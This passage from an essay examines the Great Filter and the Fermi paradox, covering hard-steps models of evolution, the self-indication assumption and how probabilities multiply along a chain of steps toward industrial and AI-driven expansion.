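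In the 1990s Robin Hanson gave the name Great Filter to whatever explains why we see no sign of other civilizations. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to expansion through space, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals with big brains. Since hardly any planet seems to get through all of them, at least one step must be extremely unlikely. If that step is behind us, the remaining ones may be easy, but if it is ahead, species like ours nearly always fail to expand, whether because they destroy themselves or for some other reason. Bostrom therefore hoped that nobody would find life on Mars, because such a discovery would suggest that the early steps are easy and the hard one is still to come.

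In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the silence isn't surprising. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. If each factor is 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 10⁴³. If each factor could instead be anything between 0 and 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but about 21% of such galaxies are empty, because a few very small factors are enough to make a civilisation unlikely anywhere in the galaxy.

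"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, given realistic uncertainties and our failure to detect other civilizations. This removes much of the threat that this failure poses to the thesis, because there may be no other civilizations to detect. But if we are alone, supporters also have no other cases to point to.

The self-indication assumption causes trouble for the thesis. Among a million planets, we should expect about one visible expansion if one in a million reaches our stage and then certainly expands, or if every planet reaches our stage and one in a million then expands. Both cases make a silent sky about equally likely, but the second puts a million times as many people in our position, so the assumption strongly favours it. Katja Grace made this argument in 2010. Someone who uses the assumption to argue that computers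 were nearly certain should therefore worry that planets at our stage rarely go on to expand.

### Hard steps in evolution

The timing of evolution is a clue to where the filter lies. Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which will probably stay habitable for only about another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we should expect such a late arrival if intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late.

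If n very unlikely steps all have to happen within a period T, the average time left over on the successful planets is

T / (n + 1).

If T is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion years remain, n is four or five. In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Michael Bonsall applied a more detailed version of the model to the known dates and concluded that such transitions probably take longer, typically, than the Earth's lifetime.

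In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright disputed the whole approach, arguing that conditions on Earth set the pace of evolution. Large animals need a lot of oxygen, for example, and the air has held enough of it for only a small part of the planet's history. On this view, people evolved roughly when conditions allowed. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened repeatedly, with the other lineages dying out or losing to the first. Astronomers could help test this by looking for oxygen on distant planets.

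If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligent species should be more common, and the lack of any sign of them is stronger evidence against the view that such species reliably expand. If Carter is right, the filter that keeps them rare may already be behind us.

We can also apply Carter's reasoning to industry. Our species took about 300,000 years to build computers. If building them had been another step as hard as the others, it would usually have taken hundreds of millions of years on the planets where it happened. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance of a gap this short is about 1 in 3,700, so building computers was almost certainly much easier than the other steps. But the calculation assumes that an intelligent species can survive for hundreds of millions of years. If such species usually die out within a million years or so, those that built computers would all have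 done so quickly, even if the step was very hard.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose we grant the first step of the thesis, about invention, and give each of the other six an 80% chance. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

The steps aren't fully independent, though. AI that could do any mental work would help design its successors, remove bottlenecks in the economy and make goods cheaper. Good schools and open debate help a society both keep its knowledge and industrialise. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a favourable world, where each step has a 98% chance, and an unfavourable one, where each has 62%. The average chance of each step is still 80%.

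| How the six steps are related | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 26% |
| Favourable or unfavourable world | 47% |
| All hold or all fail together | 80% |

In the middle case, each success is evidence that we live in the favourable world. After five steps have held, the chance that the sixth will hold has risen from 80% to about 95%.

Achieving some links can make others less likely. A society that burns its coal quickly may industrialise sooner but leave too little for another attempt. Very fast progress in AI could make disasters more likely, and machines that make goods plentiful could take away the wages people need to buy them. These connections lower the total, so it could be less than 26%.

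The estimate can also depend on how finely someone divides the chain. A reader told Nielsen that his result depended on the number of steps, because he gave each one a middling probability. Nielsen answered that splitting a step in two can't change the chance of getting through it. That is mathematically correct, but the reader was right about how people tend to assign probabilities. Someone who splits our six steps into twelve and still gives each an 80% chance will end up with 7%. Avoiding this requires giving each step a probability that assumes all the earlier ones have held. The smaller the step, the closer to 100% that probability will usually be.
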